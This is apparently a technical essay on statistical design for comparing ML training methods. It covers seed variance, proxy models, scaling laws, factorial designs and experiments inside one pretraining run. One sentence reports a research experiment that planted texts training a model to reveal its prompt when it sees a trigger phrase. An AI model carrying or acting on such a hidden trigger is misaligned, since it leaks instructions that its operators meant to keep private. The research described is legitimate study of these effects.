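So far we have assumed that different seeds produce models of different quality. Jordan questioned this for image classifiers. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times with identical settings on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the luckiest runs exceeded 95 percent.

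If those seeds had produced better models, a model that did well on half of the test images should also have done well on the other half. But the top quarter of models on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best model on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Jordan explains the spread with a property called calibration, which Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 to hold approximately for repeated training runs. Suppose the task is to label images "cat" or "not cat", and q is the share of runs that would label a given image "cat". Calibration means that among all images with the same q, a fraction q really are cats.

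Consider the images with q = 0.3. The 30 percent of runs that answer "cat" are wrong on 70 percent of these images, and the 70 percent that answer "not cat" are wrong on the other 30 percent. The error rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, or in general 2q(1 − q). On any one of these images, whether a random run gets it right is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance q(1 − q) = 0.21. The variance is half the error rate, and this holds for every value of q. If the runs don't differ in real quality, their mistakes on different images are unrelated, so a score averaged over n images has

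variance between runs ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 10 percent and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points even if every run produces an equally good model. Any real differences in quality add to this. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 two-class tasks that can be made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance.

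For the full ten-class task, Jordan instead measured how often runs got each image wrong, calculated the variance that unrelated mistakes would produce, and subtracted it from the observed variance. The remainder estimates how much the models would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. Expressed as a standard deviation, it was 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test set. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 0.034 and 0.118.

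This is a serious argument for single runs. If every seed gives nearly the same true accuracy, evidence that model B is better than model A is also evidence that method B is better than method A. The scores are still noisy, and two runs of one method typically differ by 0.21 points on the 10,000 test images. But the developer can reduce that noise with more test images, which usually cost far less than more training. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 images would reduce the typical difference to about 0.08 points. A calculation that holds σ fixed as the test set grows would be too pessimistic.

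Jordan reports several limits to this result. When the CIFAR-10 network was trained for 4 passes over its images instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 in true accuracy, so nearly all of the spread came from real differences between the trained networks. Doubling the learning rate from its best value multiplied the variance in true accuracy by five. In the fine-tuning experiment with BERT, true accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and it isn't obvious which of these cases they resemble.

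The most important limit for language models is probably distribution shift, where the test differs in kind from the training data. When Jordan tested the ImageNet networks on sketches of the same objects, the standard deviation of true accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ on average by more than a point. Held-out text from the training collection resembles the ordinary ImageNet test, but an exam, a programming benchmark or a test of harmful behaviour may be closer to the sketches.

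Later work supports this caution. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, whose 2024 analysis Jordan cites in a revised version of the paper, studied a much simpler classifier and found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of input depends more on the random starting weights. The results in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also support it, since run-to-run variation there was twice the sampling error. If the runs had been equally good, their spread could not have exceeded the sampling error given by the usual formula. A ratio of two implies that at least three quarters of the variance came from real differences between the models.

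Giving both methods the same seed would not remove the spread either. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from the same seed after multiplying one starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. Bitwise-reproducible training would let a developer repeat a run exactly, but it would not remove the spread from a comparison of methods, because a new method changes far more than one weight.

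### Picking the winner

A developer who has to use one of two methods may not need evidence in the statistical sense. Suppose that the methods cost the same, nothing favours either in advance, and B is truly better by δ. The observed gap follows a bell curve with mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, so the better method comes out ahead with probability

Φ(δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below x. Picking the observed winner is the best available rule, and the table shows how well it does. The expected loss is the size of the true difference multiplied by the chance of picking the wrong method.

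| True difference | Chance of picking the better method | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 64% | 0.18σ |
| σ | 76% | 0.24σ |
| 2σ | 92% | 0.16σ |
| 3σ | 98% | 0.05σ |

The expected loss is at most 0.24σ, or 0.12 points when σ is 0.5 points, because mistakes are likely only when the methods are close and the choice matters little. A significance test would be a poor guide to this decision. If the new method is better by σ, a comparison of two single runs is significant at the 5 percent level only 11 percent of the time, so a developer who waited for a significant result before switching would usually keep the worse method.

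The case for single runs is even stronger when there are many methods to try. Suppose a developer can afford eight runs and the true effects of the candidate methods also have standard deviation σ. Running two candidates four times each and keeping the winner gives an expected gain of 0.50σ over an average candidate. Running eight candidates once each gives 1.0σ, because the wider search more than makes up for the less reliable choice.

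The winner's score is misleading when the developer publishes it as a finding. In the eight-way search, the winner scores on average 2.0σ above an average candidate, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. The rule also produces a winner every time, even when all eight methods are equally good. Readers who want to know whether the method will help them need an estimate of its effect, and the search gives an inflated one. Fresh runs of the winner and the baseline would correct this, since luck in the search doesn't carry over to them.

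The rule does not protect against confounding. A developer who always runs new methods on the better cluster will tend to pick them whether or not they work. And if the new method is more expensive, or replaces a safety procedure that developers already understand, a 76 percent chance of being right may not justify the switch.

### The defence of whole-lake experiments

Ecologists have debated unreplicated experiments for decades because some study whole lakes and can seldom treat more than one. Carpenter (1990), in *Large-Scale Perturbations*, agrees that researchers should replicate whenever they can, but argues that statistical constraints should not dictate the scale of research. A developer who has answered what they can with small-scale trials might make the same argument about questions that arise only at full scale.

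A little replication may not help much. *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments*, by Carpenter, simulated experiments on how predatory fish affect the growth of algae and other plants in lakes. Experiments with five treated and five untreated lakes detected the effect more than 80 percent of the time, if the quantity of fish changed tenfold and stayed changed for at least three to five years. With two or three lakes of each kind, researchers would run a great risk of missing a real effect. Carpenter often preferred one treated lake and one reference lake, followed by more such pairs in other places and years.

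That series of pairs is a form of replication, so it can be strong evidence even though each pair is weak. A developer who compares the same two methods once in each of six model generations has six blocks, and can analyse them as such if a coin toss decides which method gets which machines.

Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, goes further and argues that replication is unnecessary when a theory predicts an effect far larger than the background variation. He divides the chance explanations for a difference into two. Let pₛ be the probability that sampling and measurement error would produce it, and pₗ the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. The probability that at least one of them would is

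p₀ = pₛ + pₗ − pₛpₗ

Researchers can calculate pₛ from their samples, but they have to judge pₗ from what they know about lakes. Oksanen considers the ordinary significance test sufficient when experienced ecologists agree that pₗ is close to zero.

For training runs, the local factors are the seed, the hardware and the date. In the example with a 0.8-point lead and a σ of 0.5, the seed alone would produce a gap at least that large about 26 percent of the time, so pₗ is at least 0.26 however long the test is. If the lead were 5 points, the seed's contribution to pₗ would be negligible. The defence works for very large effects, but only if the developer knows roughly how large σ is, which again raises the problem of borrowing σ.

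Hurlbert replied that Oksanen's defence covers only the narrow class of experiments where researchers know beforehand that the effect will be much larger than the background variation. He also pointed out that an unreplicated experiment can easily confirm a false theory. With enough samples, as in his beetle example, the test will almost always find a difference even if the treatment does nothing, and half the time the difference will be in the predicted direction. A valid test at the 5 percent level would confirm the prediction by accident only 2.5 percent of the time. Oksanen later conceded in *The devil lies in details* that the label "pseudoreplication" is warranted when researchers present chance contrasts as statistically demonstrated effects.

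Researchers can also compromise by replicating only the baseline method. Carpenter describes a comparison of one manipulated lake with nine reference lakes. With nine baseline runs, one run of a new method and an estimated σ of 0.5, the new method would need a lead of about 1.2 points to pass the usual test. Five runs of each would lower that to 0.7. Oksanen notes that we also can't tell from a single treated unit whether the treatment raised the average or only increased the spread. An outstanding run might therefore come from a method that is usually no better and sometimes much worse.

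### What a training run has in place of "before"

Whole-lake researchers also have the advantage that a lake exists before anyone treats it. They can sample the treated lake and the reference lake for years and check whether the difference between them changed when the treatment began. This cancels out permanent differences between the lakes and weather that affects both equally.

Even a long record doesn't identify the cause of a change. Carpenter recounts an analysis by Box and Tiao of ozone in Los Angeles from 1956 to 1972. Ozone fell abruptly, by more than eight times the standard error of the estimate. A new freeway had diverted traffic at about the same time as a new law changed the composition of gasoline, so the ozone record could not separate their effects.

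Unlike a lake in an ecological experiment, a pretraining run has no baseline from before the treatment. It starts from random weights that perform at chance, and a new optimizer affects it from the first step. The previous generation of the model can't serve as the baseline because it came from a different run with its own seed, cluster and date.

The closest equivalent in AI training is to start both runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. A developer can do this to compare two fine-tuning procedures, or two data mixtures for the end of pretraining. The two models are then identical at the start, which two lakes never are. The developer still needs a run with the old procedure as a control, because the model's score might have risen under that procedure too.

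Starting from a shared checkpoint doesn't remove chance variation in the training that follows. All 1,000 of Jordan's fine-tuning runs with the larger BERT model started from the same pretrained weights, and their scores still had a standard deviation of 2.24 points. Splitting later may reduce this variation, since the final networks disagreed less when Jordan altered a weight partway through training instead of at the start. Both branches also share a single pretraining run, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for another.

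### Which single-seed claims survive in reinforcement learning

In Verma's account of reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, σ is about 5 points, so detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44 runs per method, and a gain of 2 takes nearly 100. With σ known, two single runs would have to differ by about 14 points to pass the usual significance test. If one method is truly 2 points better, picking the higher-scoring run would identify it only 61 percent of the time.

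Verma therefore rejects single-seed claims that a method improves accuracy by 2 points or that it is stable across runs, which is a claim about σ. Verma also retracted an earlier single-seed claim that the 4-bit format matched the quality of the 16-bit one.

A single run is more reliable for measuring speed. Verma tested EAGLE-3, a technique in which a small model drafts several words at a time for a larger model to check, and recorded how much of each draft the larger model accepted. The results varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across the settings tested, so Verma considers a single-seed estimate defensible to within about 2 points.

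Verma argues that such small variation within one trial means the variation between seeds must also be small. That doesn't follow, just as you can't learn about other fields by weighing more corn from one. The speed claim is still sound because it concerns one finished system, so the prompts are the right units. Showing that some way of training the small model improves its drafts would require several small models, each trained separately.

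## The case for substitutes: smaller runs, experiments inside one run, and published models

The arguments so far assume that a developer can train at least one full-size model with each method. At the frontier there may be only one full-size run, and the developer has to choose its optimizer and data before it starts. König and colleagues argue that researchers then have to approximate the experiment they would like to run, and that every way of saving compute adds assumptions that may be false and sometimes can't be tested.

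### What the substitutes replace

König and colleagues' treatment effect, written as a formula for a treatment a, an outcome y and a recipe ψ, is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E averages over the variation between runs. Suppose ψ is the recipe for a model with 90 billion parameters (weights), the change a adds mathematical text to the pretraining data, and y is the score on a reasoning test. The ideal experiment would train many such models with the extra text and many without it, and compare the average scores.

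A developer can run a cheaper experiment by changing one of the symbols. They can replace ψ with the recipe for a model of 1 billion parameters, replace a with fine-tuning a finished model on the mathematical text, or measure the loss as y instead of the reasoning score.

König and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe what can go wrong. An estimate has statistical validity if it is precise enough to rely on, and internal validity if the treatment really caused the difference. It has external validity if the effect also holds for the recipe that the developer cares about, and construct validity if the experiment used the treatment and outcome that the question was about. In a comparison of two single runs, the seed threatens statistical validity, while a cluster or month that only one method used threatens internal validity. The substitutes carry different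 risks:

| Substitute | What the researcher has to assume | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | The effect is the same at full size, or changes predictably | External |
| A cheaper treatment or outcome | The cheap version measures the same thing | Construct |
| Documents within one run | Training on one document does not affect the result for another | Internal |
| Published models | Models that used the method do not differ systematically in other ways | Internal |

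Privacy research shows how a substitute that takes less compute can mislead. To test whether an attacker could extract private documents from a model, researchers often fine-tune an already trained model on the documents for several passes and then attack it. But in pretraining, a model typically sees a document once and soon forgets most of what it saw early on. König and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate leakage.

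### Smaller models as stand-ins

A proxy model is a model trained by a scaled-down version of the full recipe. The simplest way to use proxies is to train a small model with each method and assume that the winner would also win at full size. The alternative is to train several sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula for how the result changes with scale. A common form is

L(C) = A/C^α + E

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and A, α and E are constants fitted separately for each method. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. König and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computing.

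Scaling laws can in principle predict that a method that does better than another in small runs will do worse in large ones. Suppose method A has a loss of 2.0 + 1.0/C^0.2 and method B has a loss of 1.9 + 1.2/C^0.2, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. At the smallest scale, A's loss is lower by 0.1. The curves cross at 32 times that compute, and at 1,000 times, B's loss is lower by about 0.05.

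The extrapolation also magnifies noise in the measurements. If a developer measures the gap once at C = 1 and once at C = 10, and knows the exponent, the predicted gap at C = 1,000 is about 2.03 times the second measurement minus 1.03 times the first. With the same σ at both sizes, this prediction is about 2.3 times as noisy as one measured gap. Having to estimate the exponent adds more noise.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested both approaches on the choice of pretraining data. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They treated the ranking of collections at 1 billion parameters as correct, based on the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over all three seeds. When they compared two collections using models of 150 million parameters, the winner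 also won at 1 billion about 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

That is a good result for so little computation. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. A 150-million-parameter run therefore needs about 2 percent as much computation as a 1-billion-parameter run. The researchers also tried eight versions of a scaling law, and none gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking the collections at one small size. The trends of different collections often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell true crossings from noise.

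The choice of outcome also mattered. Small models solve so few programming problems that their accuracy barely distinguishes one collection from another. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the small models gave to the correct answers, the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80 percent. In König and colleagues' terms, this probability is a proxy outcome, and here it predicted the real outcome better than the small models' accuracy did.

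An accuracy of 80 percent on pairs does not mean that the best small-scale collection has an 80 percent chance of being the best at full scale. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, studies how much a decision can lose when its evidence has a given agreement score, and points out that pairwise accuracy ignores how serious each mistake is. Twenty-five collections form 300 pairs. A ranking that puts the worst collection first and orders the others correctly gets only 24 pairs wrong, which makes it 92 percent accurate. This is an extreme case, and small runs are unlikely to fail in exactly that way. But a developer who will use only one collection should ask how much worse the recommended one is than the best.

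Proxies have done even better when the candidates were different mixtures of the same ingredients. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of such runs, fits a formula to 512 models of only 1 million parameters. The formula predicts the result from the ingredients' proportions and some of their pairwise products. At 1 billion parameters, its ranking of 64 new mixtures had a correlation of 0.975 with the true ranking, and it ordered about 94 percent of pairs correctly. One likely reason is that the formula pools hundreds of runs, so the luck of any one run matters little.

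### When the ranking flips

Experiments on a small model can also give the wrong answer for a larger one, even when the two are close in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited supply of text. With 35 million parameters and text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower average loss than 24. With 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats. Larger models can memorize more, which may be why fewer repetitions worked better at that size.

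More small runs would not have corrected this mistake. Let b be the difference between a method's effect at the small size and its effect at full size. With n small runs per method, each with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the estimated effect is

2σ²/n + b²

and only the first term shrinks as n grows. This resembles the earlier case of each method having a cluster of its own, where extra seeds could not remove the difference between clusters.

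The formula also shows when small runs are a better choice than full-size ones. One pair of full-size runs has no b, but its expected squared error is 2σ². If σ is the same at both sizes, many small runs will be more accurate than one full-size pair whenever b is less than σ√2, which is 0.71 points when σ is 0.5. But b can't be estimated from small runs alone. König and colleagues stress that somebody has to train larger models to check whether the result carries over.

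The ranking of two datasets can flip even when model size stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text, and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one. The ranking flipped on both the loss and the average of five benchmarks, with three seeds per setting. Even though both collections were trained at the same learning rate in each comparison, the choice of that rate determined which one won.

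Wang and colleagues explain the flip by considering a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on validation text by approximately

−η × (alignment) + (η²/2) × (curvature)

Alignment measures how far the training text pushes the weights in a direction that also helps with the validation text. Curvature measures how quickly that help fades or reverses as the step gets longer. Alignment dominates when η is small, but at ordinary learning rates curvature can outweigh it and reverse the ranking.

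They therefore recommend training the proxies with a very low learning rate. When they used a rate about thirty times lower than usual, the ranking of 23 data recipes at 125 million parameters had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking at 1 billion, where they had tuned the training separately for each recipe. This method suits comparisons of data, but it would be of little use for comparing optimizers, because those comparisons are about how optimizers behave at realistic learning rates.

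Some effects do not exist in small models, so a scaling law fitted to small models cannot reveal them. To study those effects, it helps to include the experiment in a large training run that is already planned.

### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They carried out ten experiments in that single run, altering 1.8 percent of the training data in total. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs, so ten separate runs on the same machine would have taken five months. They also trained models of three other sizes with the same alterations, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.

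One experiment measured contamination, which happens when benchmark questions leak into the training text. The researchers inserted some questions four times and others up to 144 times. By the end of training, the model scored about 1 percentage point too high on the questions inserted four times and 19 points too high on those inserted 144 times. In another experiment, they planted texts that taught the model to reveal its prompt when it encountered a trigger phrase. In a third, they replaced 0.09 percent of the data with synthetic mathematics problems, after which the model could solve some problems with more steps than any it had trained on.

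A change of experimental unit makes this possible. In the contamination experiment, the treatment applies to individual questions, each with its own outcome. The run is like a field with thousands of small plots that the researcher can fertilize separately. In effect, the run is a block in which treated and untreated questions share one seed, one cluster and one set of dates, so those influences cannot explain a difference between them.

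It is only one block, however, so the many questions give a precise estimate of the effect in this model but don't show how much the effect would vary with another seed or recipe. Contamination did have a larger effect in larger models, and only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve the mathematics problems.

The approach also assumes that the experiments do not interfere with each other, which is questionable because they all alter the same weights. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome is the same regardless of which others are present. Checking independence directly would require a full run for every combination of experiments.

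They test for interference with short runs instead. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they replace about 1 percent of the data with the material for one experiment, train for 100 steps, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They then return to the checkpoint and repeat this for the next experiment. The results form a grid of experiments against outcomes, in which a large number off the diagonal means one experiment affected another's outcome. A final short run includes all the experiments together.

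The researchers checked whether the test could detect interference by trying it on benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among the experiments themselves, and got similar results with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

This is reassuring, though a test of a hundred steps could miss an interaction that builds up over a hundred thousand. The test would also miss small effects, because it compares effects with the ordinary fluctuation of scores between nearby checkpoints. And it could not cover one of the ten experiments, which depended on keeping certain texts out of the entire run. The other evidence is that the run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs.

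Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared the altered model with a baseline trained from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, apart from the alterations. On 10,000 questions kept out of training, the baseline scored 55.51 percent and the altered model 55.15 percent. This 0.36-point difference is smaller than its sampling error, which is about 0.7 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the experiments did little detectable harm.

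### Treated and untreated documents

Researchers can also find experiments in training runs that nobody designed as experiments. König and colleagues describe two such designs by Lesci and colleagues. The first estimates how much a model memorizes the documents it trains on. Comparing training documents with held-out ones only at the end of training could mislead, because one group may have been harder from the start.

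Lesci and colleagues use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the average loss on a group of documents is 3.10 before the model trains on them and 2.90 afterwards, while the loss on held-out documents falls from 3.05 to 3.03 over the same period. The estimated effect is (2.90 − 3.10) − (3.03 − 3.05) = −0.18. The calculation removes any fixed difference between the groups and any improvement they share. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first group.

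Ecologists make the same before-and-after comparison with lakes. A pretraining run has no "before" to measure, but researchers can test the model on a document before and after it trains on that document.

Lesci and colleagues' other design concerns tokenization, the division of text into pieces. A developer ranks possible pieces, mainly by how common they are, and gives each one above a cutoff its own entry in the model's vocabulary. Common pieces differ from rare ones in many ways, but because the cutoff is arbitrary, pieces just above it should closely resemble those just below it. They compare the model's behaviour on these two groups, a method statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. The estimate applies to pieces near the cutoff and may not hold for very common ones.

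Interference can also bias both designs. If training on one document makes the model better at similar held-out documents, subtracting the held-out group's improvement removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Experiments inside one run don't help a developer choose between two optimizers. An optimizer adjusts all the weights, and the model uses those same weights for every document and test question. A developer could use one optimizer for half the batches and another for the rest, but both would shape the same model. At best, the experiment might show which optimizer fits its own batches more closely. Switching optimizers halfway through would confound the optimizer with the stage of training. Like the optimizer, the architecture, the learning rate and any large change to the data mixture affect the whole run, so the run remains the experimental unit for all of them.

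### Using every run for every factor

A developer who has to compare whole runs can still get more out of each one. In a factorial design, the developer changes several factors at once and trains a model with each combination. With three factors at two settings each, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. The scores below are invented, and a plus sign means the new version of a factor:

| Run | Optimizer | Data | Schedule | Score |
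|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | 70.5 |
| 2 | + | − | − | 72.2 |
| 3 | − | + | − | 70.3 |
| 4 | + | + | − | 73.0 |
| 5 | − | − | + | 69.8 |
| 6 | + | − | + | 71.7 |
| 7 | − | + | + | 70.8 |
| 8 | + | + | + | 72.9 |

The four runs with the new optimizer average 72.45 and the four with the old one average 70.35, so the optimizer's effect is 2.1 points. In each group, half the runs use the new data and half use the new schedule, so the effects of data and schedule cancel. Regrouping the same eight runs gives an effect of 0.7 for the data and −0.2 for the schedule. If the developer changed one factor at a time, comparing four runs with four for each factor would take four baseline runs and four for each change, or 16 in total.

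The design also shows whether one factor's effect depends on the others. The optimizer adds 2.4 points with the new data and 1.8 with the old. The interaction between optimizer and data is half the difference, or 0.3 points. The other interactions are −0.1 for optimizer and schedule, 0.4 for data and schedule, and −0.2 for all three.

Using eight runs to estimate eight quantities (the overall average and seven effects) leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating σ. Statisticians get around this by assuming that most of the effects are close to zero, so that they can estimate σ from the size of the small estimates.

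A half-normal plot lets a reader do this by eye. It shows the absolute sizes of the effects, in order, against the sizes expected from pure noise. Effects that are only noise fall roughly on a straight line through the origin, and real effects lie above it. In the example, a line through the six smaller effects would put the largest at about 0.9 points. The largest is the optimizer's effect, which is well above that at 2.1 points.

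Lenth's method, published in 1989, turns the same idea into a calculation. The median size of the seven effects is 0.3. The median size of pure noise is about two thirds of its standard error, so multiplying by 1.5 gives a first estimate of the standard error, 0.45. The method then drops any effect more than 2.5 times that large, which removes the optimizer. The median size of the other six is 0.25, which gives a revised standard error of 0.375. With seven effects, an estimate has to exceed 3.76 times this standard error, or 1.41 points, to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only the optimizer's does. If the developer knew from other runs that σ was 0.5, the threshold would be 0.69 points, and the effect of the data would also barely exceed it.

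A factorial design can also account for hardware differences. Suppose runs 2, 3, 5 and 8 use one cluster and the others use a second. Each cluster then has two runs with the new version of each factor and two with the old. If one cluster adds 0.4 points to every score, that changes only the estimated three-way interaction, which is usually the least interesting of the seven effects. The runs could be split between two weeks in the same way to account for differences in date.

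### How the shortcut performs on small language models

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested how well Lenth's method works by repeating the runs. The experiment combined five changes to a model with about 51 million active parameters. Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations. This halves the number of runs but makes some effects indistinguishable, which statisticians call aliasing. For instance, the effect of each change is mixed with the joint interaction of the other four, and repeating the runs cannot separate them. The designer has to assume that such complicated interactions are small.

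Lenth's method estimated σ at about 0.020 nats from one run per combination, while the repeated runs gave 0.0036. The method's main assumption is that few effects are real, but many were, so it overestimated the noise almost sixfold. In this case the error made it too cautious. It detected the three largest effects but missed several interactions and a real benefit from extra normalization (a rescaling of the signals inside the network).

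The experiment also shows why it helps to test changes in combination. Adding an attention gate to the plain baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, but averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate made almost no difference. A developer who tested it only on the baseline would have expected a benefit that largely disappears when the gate is combined with other improvements.

Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, proposes using factorial designs in stages. A 16-run screen first identifies the most harmful settings. Repeated runs then check the promising recipes, and a finer search explores the region around them. The study used 613 runs of small language models and varied five factors: depth, width, learning rate, batch size and the length of the final decline in the learning rate. The screening runs lasted 2, 5 or 10 minutes.

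In the single-run screen at 2 minutes, a longer final decline appeared to increase the loss by 0.045 bits per byte. With five seeds per combination, the effect was 0.005 at 5 minutes and −0.001 at 10 minutes, and neither differed significantly from zero. Chavarro Polania concludes that the original effect did not replicate. But the repeated runs were also longer, and the other effects shrank in longer runs too. The effect of batch size fell from 0.185 at 2 minutes to 0.082 at 5 and 0.035 at 10. So the first estimate may have been due to chance, or it may have reflected a real effect that shrinks quickly as training continues.

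The other four factors kept significant effects in the repeated runs. The screen did less well at finding the single best recipe. In three of five attempts, 16 randomly chosen runs included a recipe at least as good as the screen's. But random search did not provide an estimate of how much each factor contributed.

Another ranking reversed in the later stages. At 10 minutes, a model with 39.8 million parameters was the best of the screened recipes, with a loss of 1.089 compared with 1.096 for a model with 50.3 million. After an hour, the larger model had the lower loss, at 0.975 compared with 0.984. Short runs favoured the smaller model because it can complete more training steps in the same time. Chavarro Polania's staged approach guards against this bias by carrying several candidates forward to longer runs.

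### Learning from models that already exist

Researchers can avoid training altogether by comparing published models. They make a table with one row per model, listing its scores and features of its training recipe, and look for relationships between the two. König and colleagues note that this method builds on the millions of dollars developers have already spent on training, and provides evidence from full-size models. Researchers have used the method to derive scaling laws and to choose pretraining data.

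Nobody assigned methods to the published models at random. Developers who adopt a new architecture often adopt new data at the same time, and models that share a method also tend to come from the same period, so the date is a confounder. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they know about them, and developers often keep their data mixtures secret. Even with full disclosure, a recipe may have thousands of features, and there are few well-documented large models to compare.

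Publication also introduces bias. König and colleagues cite evidence that some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. If a developer trains ten equally good models, the best will score about 1.5σ above the average, or nearly 0.8 points when σ is 0.5, so a method popular among such developers would look better than it is.

Pooling models from many developers gives a more precise estimate of a method's effect, but that estimate is an average over the developers' recipes. If the method helps some recipes and harms others, the average could be near zero, which would mislead developers in both groups.

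A little additional training can remove some of the confounding. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose work König and colleagues discuss, suspected that newer models did well partly because their developers had trained them on material resembling the tests. They therefore fine-tuned older and newer models on the same relevant material before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it now measures how well a model adapts to a test rather than what it learned in pretraining.

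## How far pretraining results move when only the seed changes

Most of the examples so far assumed that σ is 0.5 points. Several groups have measured σ for pretraining by training the same model many times with different seeds. The loss hardly changes from seed to seed, while some benchmark scores vary by a few tenths of a point and others by several points.

### Why one bit is enough

When Jordan changed one weight by a tenth of a percent, the two networks disagreed about as much as they did with a new seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that an even smaller change is enough. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, then trained it again after changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks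 differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the training images, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three.

The difference grows because the optimizer calculates each adjustment from the current weights. Two networks with slightly different weights get slightly different adjustments, which move them further apart, so their next adjustments differ more. Each pass over the images took about a hundred adjustments. Summers and Dinneen found that in a network with only one layer, the altered copy stays close to the original throughout training.

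By the end of training, the two classifiers were very different networks, but they scored 90.0 and 90.12 percent. So instability explains why identical recipes give different models, but we can't infer from it how much their scores will differ.

It does explain a surprising regularity. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed, and the spread in accuracy was about the same every time:

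| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the images | 0.25 |
| Random cropping and flipping of the images | 0.23 |
| Rounding differences in the GPU software | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |

Changing a single bit of one randomly chosen weight gave roughly the same spread. Any disturbance to the weights seems to set off the same process, and several disturbances together produce little more spread than one. The pattern also held in a small language model.

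The timing of a disturbance matters too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and finished training both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises in the middle, the networks have settled into separate low-loss regions. Altering one weight near the start of training reliably caused such a rise, but doing so later did not. Training was more stable when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start or when the network was wider or shallower, but none of these changes removed the early instability.

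Summers and Dinneen found that delaying the randomness helped less. When they kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. This is probably because their randomness then continued at every step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Comparing methods is more like Summers and Dinneen's experiment, because a new optimizer or data mixture affects every step while it is in use.

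### The loss moves very little

The loss is a precise measure because it is averaged over every token of a held-out text and is sensitive to small changes in the probability of each one. In the language model that Summers and Dinneen trained, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 75.5, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.19, which corresponds to 0.0025 nats of loss. The standard deviation was 0.0014 nats in the nanoGPT speedrun and 0.0036 in Sengupta's repeated runs. These models are all small, but they differ in architecture and data, and the standard deviation is a few thousandths of a nat for each.

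With σ at 0.003 nats, two runs of the same method would differ by 0.01 nats or more only about 2 percent of the time. Many changes of method have effects larger than 0.01 nats. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train models with plentiful computing but only 200 million tokens of text. They first tuned the training of single models at four sizes and fitted a scaling law, which predicted a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They then averaged the outputs of many separately trained models with 300 million parameters each. The predicted loss for an unlimited number of these models was 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning.

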